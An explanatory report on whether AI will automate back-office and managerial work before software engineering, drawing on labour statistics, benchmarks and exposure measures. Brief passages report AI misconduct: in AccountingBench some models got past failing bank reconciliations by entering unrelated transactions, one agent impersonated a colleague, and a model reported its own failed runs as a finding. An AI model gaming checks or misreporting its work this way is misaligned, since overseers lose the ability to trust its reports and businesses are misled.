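# Will AI automate back-office and middle-management work before software engineering?

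## What is being claimed, and what would "first" mean?

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do parts of many office jobs, from answering customers' questions to writing computer programs. Economists, executives and investors disagree about which of these jobs AI will take over first. Some think current AI can automate clerical work and much of what managers do, but can't replace the people who build software. Others think software jobs will go first because AI is best at writing code.

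In this report, back-office work means the clerical and administrative work that keeps a firm running: payroll, billing, bookkeeping, records and routine human resources (HR). It also includes customer support, which is not strictly back-office work because it deals with the public, but which economists who worry about clerical jobs usually include. A middle manager is someone who reports to a manager and supervises other managers or staff.

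### Who holds which view

The clerical half of the claim appears in a June 2026 New York Times article, also published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Forget coders. The real AI threat is in the back office*. It reported that many economists worry less about programmers than about customer service representatives, bookkeepers, payroll clerks and HR specialists. Jung Ho Choi, who teaches accounting at Stanford, said firms may see the back office as a cost center, a department that spends money but isn't the company's main business, and therefore as an obvious place to cut. Michelle Yin and other economists at Northwestern recalculated which occupations are most exposed to AI and found secretaries and routine clerks near the top. They measured exposure as the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could speed up or perform. Sam Manning of GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI policy, argued that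 clerical workers would find it harder than engineers or lawyers to recover from losing a job.

None of these economists said that AI cannot replace software developers. Manning described software engineers as similarly exposed but better placed to find new work, and the article called mass displacement of clerical workers "a fear, not a forecast." The stronger claim that AI threatens clerks' jobs but not developers' needs other evidence.

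Some of that support comes from people who have watched AI write code. In *A.I. Isn't Coming for Every White-Collar Job. At Least Not Yet*, Metz (2026) drew on interviews with more than 50 researchers, programmers, security experts and others, and reported that code generators still required extensive oversight. The tools have improved since that report in February 2026.

Executives make the managerial half of the claim when they flatten their firms by removing layers of management and give AI as the reason. The AI Dialog's *AI Won't Replace Developers. It'll Replace Bad Managers*, an opinion piece in a small newsletter, argues that a mid-level engineering manager spends the day passing information between teams, turning business requirements into tasks and tracking who is stuck on what. If AI can do that, it concludes, managers are more likely to be replaced than the engineers under them.

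Many people in Silicon Valley hold the reverse view, that AI will automate programming first. In April, Fortune (2026) summarized their message as a warning that AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, are displacing coders and that the rest of corporate America should brace for the same. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, replied, in effect, "not so fast." Metz recounted that investors had already sold shares in early February because they expected code generators to undermine established software companies, and that many people began to fear programmers would lose their jobs first and other office workers soon after.

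Stinebrickner-Kauffman, in *First, They Came for the Software Engineers…*, a 2025 essay based on interviews with more than 25 engineers, managers and other tech workers, gave the reasoning behind the reverse view in four parts:

- Engineers staff the AI companies, so those companies understand software work better than they understand medicine or law.
- It is fairly easy to check whether code works, which makes it easier to train and test a model on code than on work that people judge by taste.
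- The internet holds enormous amounts of free code, much of it with comments explaining why the programmer wrote it that way. Nobody has published a comparable record of what an event planner does all day.
- AI labs badly want to automate their own research, and much of that research is programming.

The essay ended by leaning toward a steep decline in engineering jobs, although the interviews had turned up little sign that AI was then the main cause of tech layoffs. The first three reasons concern how good AI will get at software, and the last concerns what AI labs want as employers. Choi's argument about cost centers concerns only where an ordinary firm would like to save money. The five points are compatible because they bear on different things that could happen "first."

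### The three groups of workers

The best count of US jobs by occupation is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), based on a survey of employers. It gives figures for May 2025 and covers wage and salary workers but not the self-employed.

Office and administrative support is the largest of the survey's broad occupational groups, with 17.8 million people, or about 11 percent of all jobs. It includes 3.3 million secretaries and administrative assistants, 2.6 million customer service representatives, 1.4 million bookkeeping clerks and 153,140 payroll and timekeeping clerks. The group only roughly matches back-office work, because it also includes 328,820 mail carriers, while the survey counts the country's 912,430 HR specialists under business and financial operations.

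A payroll clerk's duties give a fair idea of clerical work. According to *Payroll and Timekeeping Clerks* in O*NET OnLine, an occupational database sponsored by the US Department of Labor, the clerk checks attendance and hours, computes wages and deductions, enters new employees into the system, issues paychecks, reconciles them with bank statements and files payroll tax returns. The clerk also answers questions about taxes and benefits and corrects mistakes in earlier paychecks. In O*NET's survey of people in the job, 91 percent called exactness extremely important. Perhaps more surprisingly, 83 percent had face-to-face discussions every day, and 72 percent talked on the phone every day.

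Managers hold 11.1 million jobs, about 7 percent of the total, but the official statistics have no category for middle managers. The official definitions, from the Office of Management and Budget (2017), classify managers by what they manage, regardless of rank. A facilities manager, for example, plans, directs or coordinates the running of buildings. The 11.1 million therefore include both 204,350 chief executives and the managers of restaurants. They exclude 1.4 million first-line supervisors of clerical staff, whom the survey counts as office support. Counting middle managers would require other sources, such as firms' own records of who reports to whom. Middle managers set priorities, pass information up and down, assign work, check on progress, and hire and evaluate the people under them.

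Software is a much smaller field. The survey counts 1,687,890 software developers and 92,230 computer programmers, together a little over 1 percent of US jobs. The difference between the two occupations matters for any argument that starts from how well AI writes code. O*NET OnLine's *Computer Programmers* describes programmers as creating, changing and testing code from specifications that developers or others draw up. Developers find out what users need, design the system, plan how its pieces will fit together and keep it running. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* states that writing code "is not their primary responsibility," although it notes that some developers write their own code instead of instructing programmers.

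Many software teams don't divide their work that neatly. Still, developers spend much of their week on other things. The New York Times (2026) reported that customers of the software company PolicyFly want a person to reassure them that the product will work for them and that they have set up their billing properly. Larger customers also bring people from several departments to "many, many meetings." Crosland, who works on the product, did not expect to automate the process much further in the foreseeable future.

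### Tasks and jobs, automation and augmentation

AI does tasks, while firms hire people for jobs, so researchers usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks, judge whether AI could help with or do each one, and add up the results. O*NET lists 21 tasks for payroll clerks and 17 for software developers. Only three of the 17 developer tasks mention programming or changing software. The others include consulting customers, setting performance standards, supervising staff and training users.

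A great strength of this method is that tasks are specific enough to test, but adding the results up to a whole job is less reliable. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, which combines five such measures, warns that all five treat the parts of a job as independent and ignore bottlenecks. Suppose AI writes a program in an hour that used to take a week, and the customer then needs a week to decide whether it is the right program. The developer's job has changed a great deal, but the project still takes more than a week. The bureau's *Employment Projections* (2026) adds that a new technology can change the mix of tasks in an occupation without changing how many people employers want in it. Newport, a computer scientist who writes about work, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now expects AI to replace large parts of jobs instead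 of whole ones.

Researchers also distinguish automation, where AI does a task in place of a person, from augmentation, where AI helps a person do it. The same task can be done either way. If software reads the time sheets, calculates everyone's pay and posts it with nobody checking, the firm has automated the calculation. If the software flags odd entries and a clerk decides what to do about them, it has augmented the clerk's work.

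Whether AI automates tasks or augments the people doing them does not determine whether jobs are lost. If a clerk can handle pay for 200 employees alone and 400 with AI's help, a firm with 2,000 employees needs five clerks instead of ten, even though AI has not replaced a person at any task. A firm can also automate a task completely and keep everyone who did it, if they have enough other work.

### Three meanings of "first"

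With these distinctions in place, "AI will automate back-office work before software engineering" could mean any of three things.

"First" could refer to **capability**, meaning that AI can do a larger share of the tasks in one occupation than in the other, to a standard an employer would accept. Tests of AI on samples of real work can help measure this.

"First" could mean that people actually use AI for more of the tasks in one occupation than in the other. Records of what people ask AI systems to do and surveys of firms are evidence about this.

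**Employment.** Jobs disappear in one occupation before they do in the other, and AI is the cause.

If "first" refers to employment, the answer also depends on whether the measure is the number or the percentage of jobs lost. A 10 percent fall in office and administrative support employment would remove about 1.8 million jobs, roughly the number of software developers and programmers in the country. The back office could therefore lose far more jobs than software while losing a much smaller share of its jobs.

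The other question is how to establish the cause. Clerical jobs were disappearing long before language models, as word processors displaced typists and accounting software displaced bookkeepers. In 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Financial Clerks* projected a 17 percent fall in payroll and timekeeping jobs between 2024 and 2034, citing productivity-enhancing technology in general. A fall in payroll jobs is therefore weak evidence about AI unless it is faster than the old trend would predict.

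The employment order also can't be inferred from the other two. The bureau puts customer service representatives and web developers in the same top category of AI exposure, but TechInformed reports that it projects customer service will lose 5 percent of its jobs by 2035 while web development grows by nearly 4 percent. These projections are consistent with each other, though they assume that technology advances at about its historical pace, which may prove badly wrong.

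An invented example shows how the three can differ. Ruth is one of five payroll clerks at a freight company, and Owen is one of its eight software developers. Both work 40 hours a week. Ruth spends 26 hours collecting time sheets, computing pay and compiling reports, and 14 hours chasing missing time sheets and talking to drivers who think the company has underpaid them. Owen spends 16 hours writing and fixing code, and 24 hours on design, meetings and deciding what to build. Suppose AI could acceptably do Ruth's 26 hours of work and Owen's 16.

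The company has not connected AI to its old payroll system, so Ruth uses AI for an hour a week, to draft emails. Owen and the other developers have had a coding agent for a year and use it for 15 of their 16 coding hours. When one of the clerks retires, the finance chief leaves the post empty, expecting AI to be running payroll soon.

| | Payroll clerks | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Hours a week that AI could do | 26 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
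| Hours a week of tasks done with AI | 1 | 15 |
| Posts at the start and after a year | 5, then 4 | 8, then 8 |

The clerks come first on capability and employment, and the developers come first on use. The figures are made up, and real tests might well reverse the top row.

The bottom row depends on how much software the company wants, which has nothing to do with AI. If the agent cuts those 15 hours of coding to five, each developer gains ten hours a week, and the eight of them together gain 80, which is two full-time developers' worth of work. Here the company has a long list of software it wants, so it keeps all eight and builds more. A company with a fixed list could manage with six. If it cut the other two jobs, developers would come first on employment as well as use, because they would have lost a quarter of their jobs and the clerks a fifth.

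Ruth's retired colleague is a realistic example, even though AI was not yet doing any of the payroll. AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter skeptical of sweeping claims about AI, cites a Harvard Business Review survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 21 percent reported large headcount cuts in anticipation of AI. Only 2 percent reported large cuts because of AI they had already put to work.

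## Does AI do office work as well as it writes software?

The freight company example assumed that AI could do 26 of a payroll clerk's 40 hours and 16 of a software developer's. Researchers test what AI can actually do by giving it samples of both kinds of work and grading the results. In tests that included both, AI has scored higher on software than on clerical tasks. But it does some other office work about as well as it programs, and the scores depend heavily on how strictly the graders mark.

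### Would a maintainer accept the code?

For several years the usual way to grade AI programmers was to run automated tests, which check whether new code does what it should. Code that passes them is often not good enough for a real project. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers of open-source projects to review AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them. The AI systems dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. METR gave them no chance to revise their work after comments, as a human programmer could, so the result is better evidence of the tests' weakness than of AI's limits.

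Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built its FrontierCode benchmark around the maintainer's decision: would you merge this change, meaning accept it into the project's code? Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, from June 2026, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, on a later version, describe the procedure:

1. An agent gets a copy of a real open-source project and a description of one problem, and works on it alone.
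2. Tests that the agent hasn't seen check whether the fix works and whether it breaks anything that used to work.
3. Graders apply a rubric that the project's maintainers wrote. It covers matters that tests tend to miss, such as whether the change follows the project's conventions and leaves unrelated code alone.
4. Some of the criteria are blockers. A change that fails any of them scores zero, and a change that passes them all earns a weighted score on the rest.
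5. The agent makes five attempts at each task.

Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026 to address the same question. In November Anthropic reported that its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent, the best of the models it compared. Under the first version's rules, a change can clear every blocker and still lose points for clumsiness, so that score would not mean that maintainers would accept half the changes. But it does mean that on hard problems the best public coding model still falls well short of what an experienced maintainer wants.

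Companies train AI on open-source code. To test agents on code they can't have seen, Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) set ten tasks in private code licensed from companies. The tasks included getting billing right, calculating taxes and moving customers to a new system. The best performer in September, Fable 5.1, succeeded in about 31 of its 80 attempts (38.8 percent).

AI can work for a long time when its goal is precisely defined. In MirrorCode, a benchmark in which AI rebuilds an existing program without seeing the original code, a model worked on one of the largest tasks for 19 days with no human help, at a cost of $2,600. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gave the best overall result in June as 56 percent, for Claude Opus 4.7. The original program defines exactly what the new one should do. A company's billing system has no such reference, which may be part of why ten ordinary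 tasks in private code were so hard.

### How AI does at office work

A fair comparison puts both kinds of work in one test, with the same models under the same rules. Xu and colleagues did this in *TheAgentCompany* (2024), a simulated software firm with its own file storage, project tracker and chat system, where other AI models play the colleagues. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best results in a 2025 update:

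| Kind of task | Tasks completed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Project management | 11 of 28 | 39% |
| Software engineering | 26 of 69 | 38% |
| Human resources | 10 of 29 | 34% |
| Administration | 2 of 15 | 13% |
| Finance | 1 of 12 | 8% |

Agents did by far the worst on the clerical tasks, although most office workers would find these much easier than the programming. Agents got stuck on pop-up windows and awkward spreadsheets. One couldn't find the colleague it needed in the chat system, so it gave another user that colleague's name. But agents did as well on the project management tasks as on the programming. Many of the project management tasks involved moving unfinished work to the next planning period and telling the people responsible, which is a fair sample of what a coordinating manager does between meetings.

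The finance score is based on only 12 tasks, so one more success would have doubled it. Gemini 2.5 Pro also dates from early 2025, and today's models are far stronger. The closest current equivalent for administrative and coordinating work is ORGWorld, described in EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). An agent works a nine-hour day in a simulated company with nine software systems, 15 simulated colleagues and a 29-document handbook. It must follow the handbook when answering routine requests while moving a project forward across departments, and new demands can arrive during the day. The day counts as a success only if the agent does everything required and nothing prohibited.

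Fable 5.2 succeeded on 69.6 percent of the days and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on 55.4 percent. Of the 18 models, 13 stayed below 20 percent. One forgotten request is enough to make a day count as a failure, even if everything else went well. Still, Fable 5.2's failure rate of almost one day in three would be bad for an employer.

AI scores much better when somebody has already defined the task and gathered the materials. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected work from professionals in 44 occupations, including order clerks, medical secretaries, customer service representatives and software developers. The professionals had an average of 14 years' experience. Experts compared the AI's document, spreadsheet or presentation with a professional's, without knowing which was which. In the autumn of 2025 they judged the best model's work as good as the professional's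 or better 47.6 percent of the time. By March 2026 OpenAI was reporting 83 percent for its GPT-5.4.

GDPval gives a model a request and background files, and the model hands in one piece of work, so a score of 83 percent doesn't mean it can do 83 percent of a job. When OpenAI published the test, it acknowledged that a list of written tasks can't capture everything most jobs involve, in a statement quoted in Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) argue in *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* that most tests of knowledge work still follow the logic of older language-processing tests, so a higher score doesn't reliably show that a system has become better at the work itself.

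AI used to be weak at operating office software, but no longer is. *Fable 5 vs. GLM-5.2 on real-world agentic tasks* (Gjorgjievski, 2026), written for a company that connects AI to business software, reports that Fable 5 completed all 47 tasks in a test across 17 tools, including Gmail, Salesforce and the customer support system Zendesk. GLM-5.2, an open model, completed 45. OSWorld 2.0 is a harder test, in which agents must carry out long tasks that run across several programs (Import AI, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6 percent on it, taking roughly 40 minutes a task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 percent and took 75 minutes. OpenAI's examples of what Astra can do on a computer include clerical tasks such as filling out online forms, updating customer records and organizing a calendar.

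AI models' scores drop sharply when nobody has organized the materials beforehand. The benchmark AA-Briefcase tests models on projects that would take weeks, with the information spread over thousands of emails, chat threads, meeting transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reported that Fable 5 did better than any other model but met every criterion on only 3 percent of the 91 tasks. Every agent also scored zero on the hardest tier of Agents' Last Exam, a Berkeley test with more than 1,500 tasks from 55 occupations, according to The College Fix's *Far from human level*.

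Most projects in the Remote Labor Index, which also comes up often in arguments about office automation, are freelance work such as architectural drawings, animation and web apps, so the index provides little evidence about clerical work. It is more useful for measuring how quickly AI is improving. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 completes 15.8 percent of the projects to a paying client's standard, up from 2.5 percent for the best agent when the index began in October 2025.

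Management is harder to test than clerical work because a manager's results depend on other people's work. One approach is to have AI run a small business. In Vending-Bench (2025), a simulation by the start-up Andon Labs, models ordered stock and set prices for a vending machine. Even models that made good money on average had runs in which they misread a delivery date and never recovered. In Project Vend, Anthropic then had a Claude model run a real shop in its office. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked.

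Newer models and better tools stopped most of the losses by the end of 2025. Anthropic had also added a second AI as chief executive to supervise the shopkeeper, but it approved most of the generous deals it was supposed to prevent. The shop was a small test, and the models are a year old. But saying no to people is a large part of a manager's work, and few of the tests above measure it.

### Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work

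Benchmark designers have to guess what an employer would accept, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, could apply its own standards as an employer. In February 2026, a researcher there tested AI on tasks from his own job, and it failed all of them (*How close is AI to taking my job?*). In October, the group ran a larger test of six models on 11 tasks covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centers and the design of experiments (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received about as much context as a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt at each task without help.

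In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch staff graded the models' work by the standard they would apply to a colleague, with 100 percent meaning that Epoch could hand the task over. The leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent. Hong, Burnham and Bye warned against reading this as 65 percent of the way to automation, since the models may have earned the easy points. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was studying so little room to write that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models. A person would have to catch that mistake before using the rest of the report.

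In November Epoch ran the test again with six newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reports that none of them met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of general benchmarks. On one task, analyzing a data center, two Claude models met the lower standard Epoch would accept from a contractor.

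Their failure on every task is slightly weaker evidence that AI can't do office work than it seems. Before the October round, Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and the staff have since partly automated that step in their daily work. If Epoch drops tasks as AI masters them, only the tasks AI fails will remain. Also, Epoch's staff are researchers, and none of the 11 tasks involved payroll or billing.

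Hong and colleagues found that the models did better on clearly defined tasks, including coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment or picking up an unwritten style from examples. If that is the real dividing line, both clerks and developers do some work that suits AI and some that doesn't. AI would be better at copying figures from a form for a clerk than at deciding what a developer should build.

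### Why coding has led

AI developers can check code automatically, which helps them train models partly by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. A model attempts a programming problem many times, tests mark each attempt within seconds, and training makes the approaches that worked more likely. Because no person needs to read the attempts, developers can run millions of them. Tests also help the finished agent, which can run its code, read the error message and try again until the tests pass.

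Training a model on tests works only as well as the tests do. In METR's study, maintainers rejected half of the changes that passed, so a model trained on tests alone learns to write code that runs but that maintainers may not want to keep.

Software also has plenty of training examples. Besides the free code that Stinebrickner-Kauffman pointed to, programmers' tools save each change with a note on why somebody made it. OpenAI has been paying for examples of office work, which suggests it can't simply download them. According to eWeek's *Inside OpenAI's New Experiment*, it asked contractors to remove anything confidential from work they had done in real jobs, then upload each piece with the manager's or colleague's request that led to it.

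Code also sits in files, and nearly everything an agent needs to fix a bug is in the project's folder. The agent can experiment on a copy and start again if something breaks, without affecting customers. Most payroll clerks, however, talk on the phone every day, and an agent can't search a call that nobody recorded. A paycheck is also harder to reverse than a change to code.

The last reason is that AI companies want coding tools for their own work, as Stinebrickner-Kauffman argued. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, notes that OpenAI's spending on AI coding for its own use is rising fast. The choice of fields for the GDPx benchmark shows the same priorities. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, picked the fields where they thought the strongest AI would have the most effect. They included software engineering, chip design and finance, and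 left out government and real estate. They argue that many tasks already aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2.

The price of AI matters more for clerical work than for software, because an hour of a clerk's time is worth less to the employer. But clerical work may not need the most expensive model. The newsletter issue *AI #172* quotes Dawn Song of Berkeley, who put the cost of Agents' Last Exam at about $15.70 a task for Fable 5 and $1.33 for Composer 2.5, two models in the same performance group.

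### Invoices, schedules and disputes

Reconciling invoices comes closest to programming. A clerk compares records of what the company ordered, what arrived and what the supplier billed. If the company ordered 100 pallets, received 96 and was billed for 100, software can spot the difference instantly, but explaining it is harder. The supplier may have sent too few, or someone at the loading dock may have miscounted, and finding out can take a phone call to the warehouse.

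Invoice work shares some of coding's advantages. A company that has paid bills for ten years has thousands of invoices with the right answers recorded, and most of the documents are already in files. Many firms would also pay for a good tool, even if the people who build AI have no particular use for one themselves. The main things missing are a full set of checks and public data, as the past invoices are kept in private ledgers.

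In scheduling, software can check little beyond rules, such as whether anyone has two meetings at once or the night shift has enough drivers. It can't test whether the sales director will resent a 7 a.m. call, or whether a meeting that three people asked for should happen at all. Calendars are also poor training data because they record the time people settled on, but not the alternatives or who gave way to whom. One advantage scheduling has over bookkeeping is that people notice a bad schedule quickly and can usually move the meeting.

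Coding's advantages don't help much with a dispute between teams. Suppose the sales team has promised a customer a new feature by June, but the engineers want to spend the spring fixing a system that keeps crashing. A manager decides for the engineers. The customer may leave in August, but nobody will know whether the system would have failed in May if the manager had chosen the feature. Trial-and-error training therefore has no right answer to learn from, except perhaps the opinions of other managers. The conversations that settle such disputes also often happen in person and leave no record. AI can probably summarize each team's case well from the emails, but no benchmark tests whether the teams would accept its decision.

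The gap between coding and office work could still narrow. ORGWorld includes software that checks whether an agent handled a whole simulated workday correctly. Developers can use this kind of check to train agents as well as test them, which would give some office work the quick feedback that programming has always had, at least for the parts whose rules can be written in a handbook.

### One month-end closing

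To see why checks matter so much, suppose the freight company hands its month-end closing to an AI agent. Closing the books means recording everything the company earned and spent that month, comparing the records with the bank statement, and finalizing the totals so the next month's books can start from them. The agent handles about 600 entries a month and gets nearly all of them right.

In March the company's tire supplier starts sending its monthly bill of $1,900 twice, once by email and once through its website, with the invoice number formatted slightly differently. The agent treats them as separate bills and pays both.

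The agent's second mistake is recording the same expense twice. One of the carriers that the company hires for extra loads always bills a month late, so at the end of March the agent correctly records an estimate of $4,000 for the carrier's work. When the $4,000 bill arrives in April, the agent records it without canceling the estimate. It repeats both mistakes every month because it uses the previous month's entries as a guide to the new ones.

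| | March | April | May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tire bill counted twice | $1,900 | $1,900 | $1,900 |
| Carrier's bill added to the estimate | $0 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Costs overstated so far | $1,900 | $7,800 | $13,700 |
| Do the two sides of the books balance? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do the books match the bank? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The standard checks pass every time. Bookkeepers enter each transaction on two sides of the accounts, and the agent does the same with its mistakes, so the accounts still balance. The bank records and the books both show two payments to the tire supplier. After twelve closings the company has overstated its costs by $66,800. By then the finance chief may well have dropped the carrier because its work seems to cost twice what it used to.

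A clerk who knew that the tire supplier bills once a month would probably have caught the duplicate bill in March. A rule that flags two bills for the same amount from one supplier would also have caught it, though it would flag the bills for many genuine repeat orders too. Such rules check bookkeeping the way tests check code, but somebody has to think of each one, often only after the mistake has cost money.

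At 600 entries a month, even a very accurate agent leaves work for a checker. An agent that gets 99 percent of entries right will average six mistakes a month. If its errors are independent, the chance of a flawless closing is 0.99^600, or about 1 in 400. At 99.9 percent accuracy, the chance rises to about 55 percent. Human clerks make mistakes too, which is why supervisors and auditors check their work. If a firm also cuts those reviewers when it brings in an agent, it will have fewer people to catch the agent's errors.

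In 2025, the accounting software company Penrose tested AI models with a benchmark called AccountingBench, which had them close a real software company's books month after month and compared the results with an accountant's. The best models' results stayed close to the accountant's for the first few months, then drifted further and further off. Today's models would very likely stay accurate for longer. But the test also showed the risk of relying on checks alone. When the books didn't match the bank's records, some models got past the checks by entering unrelated transactions that made up the difference.

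## Which occupations do exposure measures put first, and why do they disagree?

Tests like GDPval and ORGWorld cover a small sample of work. Economists compare every occupation in the country using exposure measures, which rate every task in the O*NET database. Office work and software work are almost equally exposed to AI in theory, but people use AI most for computer programmers' tasks, with customer service close behind and management well below both. Some economists think this order mostly reflects who uses AI, and their own ranking puts clerical and service workers first.

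### How an exposure score works

Most recent measures build on *GPTs are GPTs*, a paper that Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning (now at GovAI) and two colleagues released in 2023. For each task, human raters and the AI model GPT-4 judged whether a language model could cut the time it takes by at least half without lowering the quality. In the version that later researchers use most, a task scores:

- 1 if a language model could do this on its own
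- 0.5 if the model would need extra software built around it
- 0 if neither would be enough

*AI Exposure Scores* (2026) points out that these ratings describe the models of early 2023 and that people who reuse them don't always say so.

In March 2026, Anthropic published a measure called observed exposure, which counts a task only if people use Claude for it at work. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* explains the idea, and *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) gives the exact formula. A task scores zero unless the sample of Claude traffic contains at least 100 work-related uses of it and its 2023 rating is 0.5 or 1. Any other task scores between 0.5 and 1, with automated use given full weight and augmented use half. Anthropic treats every request that a company's software sends directly to Claude as automated. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores,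 weighted by the time each task takes.

Suppose every payroll clerk in the country divides the week the way Ruth does at the freight company. The ratings and usage figures here are invented.

| Task | Hours a week | 2023 rating | Uses of Claude in the sample | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering time sheets | 10 | 0.5 | 60, all automated | 0 |
| Computing pay | 8 | 0.5 | 5,000, all automated | 1 |
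| Compiling reports | 8 | 1 | 800, all augmented | 0.5 |
| Chasing missing time sheets | 6 | 0 | 300, all augmented | 0 |
| Talking to drivers | 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

The occupation's theoretical exposure is (10 × 0.5 + 8 × 0.5 + 8 × 1) ÷ 40, or 42.5 percent. Its observed exposure is (8 × 1 + 8 × 0.5) ÷ 40, or 30 percent.

Clerks in this example use Claude to chase missing time sheets, presumably by having it write the reminders. Those 300 uses don't count toward the score because the 2023 raters didn't think AI could halve the time the task takes. Entering time sheets misses the threshold by 40 uses. Another 40 automated requests would raise that task's score from 0 to 1 and the occupation's from 30 to 55 percent, though hardly anyone's work would have changed. The occupation's score would then be higher than its theoretical score, because a task the raters gave half a point can earn a full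 point from use.

Claude's records also don't show who is asking. If a café owner has Claude work out the staff's wages, that adds to the measured exposure of payroll clerks, even if the café has never employed one.

### Programmers first, customer service a close second

Theoretical exposure is nearly the same for the two kinds of work. Using the 2023 ratings, Anthropic puts it at 94 percent for computer and mathematical occupations and 90 percent for office and administrative ones. That gap is too small to show which will be automated first, particularly since the ratings were made before AI agents could use a computer.

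Observed exposure is much lower, at 33 percent for computer and mathematical occupations as a whole. Some tasks that AI could speed up never appear in the usage records. For example, the 2023 raters gave authorizing drug refills the highest exposure rating, but Anthropic has not seen anyone use Claude for it. Legal limits, missing software connections and the need for a person to check the result could hold back use.

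The individual occupations with the highest observed exposure were:

| Occupation | Observed exposure |
|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 75% |
| Customer service representatives | 70% |
| Data entry keyers | 67% |

Two of the top three are therefore back-office occupations. Anthropic increasingly sees customer service tasks in the requests that companies' software sends to Claude, which suggests that firms are building AI into their support systems, not just letting staff try it.

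The 75 percent score is for computer programmers, not software developers, who outnumber them about 18 to 1. Programmers are so few that their score hardly affects the 33 percent average for computer occupations, and it is a poor guide to developers, whose work involves less coding. Customer service, at 70 percent, employs more people than both occupations combined.

Economists did not always expect programmers to be among the most exposed workers. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) compares measures going back to 2017. The oldest, by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, estimated the chance that a machine could do a whole job, and gave low odds to jobs that needed social skill, creativity or dexterity. It drew on experience with earlier computers, which had mostly replaced routine manual and office work. In the measures published since 2020, better-paid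 and more complex jobs tend to be more exposed. The view that AI will reach clerks first fits the older measures better, but those predate ChatGPT.

### Where managers fall

Exposure measures use the official occupational categories, which have no separate entry for middle managers. For management as a whole, the most useful figures are in *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026), which draws on Claude data from February 2026 and a survey of workers from late 2024.

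| | Computer and mathematical | Office and administrative | Management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US jobs | 3.4% | 11.8% | 7.1% |
| Share of consumer conversations with Claude | 32% | 9.4% | 4.3% |
| Share of requests from companies' software to Claude | 52% | 17.6% | 3.4% |
| Workers who had used generative AI at work in the past month | 47.9% | 18.5% | 45.2% |

Managers were almost as likely as computer workers to say they used AI at work, and more than twice as likely as office workers. But little of what people ask Claude to do looks like management. Microsoft's measure, which draws on conversations with its Copilot assistant, also scores management low, at 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.26 for office work and 0.30 for computer work.

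One explanation is that managers use AI for the parts of their job that aren't managing. Steele and Cruz found that people rarely used Claude or ChatGPT to direct or coordinate other people's work, build teams or negotiate. Some of their ChatGPT figures for these activities are estimates based on similar activities, but the Claude figures are not.

The way researchers sort conversations into tasks probably lowers managers' scores too. Yin and Ogut cite a study of ChatGPT use that assigned more than 15 percent of conversations to one task, editing written materials or documents. Only 1.6 percent of workers are in occupations that list that task. A manager who asks AI to edit a memo may therefore raise the measured exposure of editors but not of managers. If an AI agent took over a manager's weekly status reports, researchers might well classify that work as writing or record-keeping too.

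The exposure measures give little support to the idea that AI will automate managers before developers. But if this were happening, the measures would probably not capture some of the evidence, because the task most often named in that argument, passing information between teams, is mostly writing and summarizing.

### Does the ranking only show who uses Claude?

Michelle Yin, one of the Northwestern economists in the New York Times article, and Burhan Ogut argue that records of AI use mix up two things: how well AI suits an occupation's work, and how many people from that occupation happen to use a particular product. They measure the imbalance with a ratio, which they write as ψ:

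ψ = the occupation's share of the platform's conversations ÷ its share of US jobs

The ratio ψ is about 9.4 for computer occupations (32 ÷ 3.4), 0.8 for office work, 0.6 for management and 0.08 for food preparation. Yin and Ogut correct for this imbalance by dividing each occupation's exposure score by its ψ, which they call reweighting.

Before the correction, the top of the list includes statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries. Afterward, customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers lead. Customer service representatives rise 145 places and office clerks 132, while statistical assistants fall 340.

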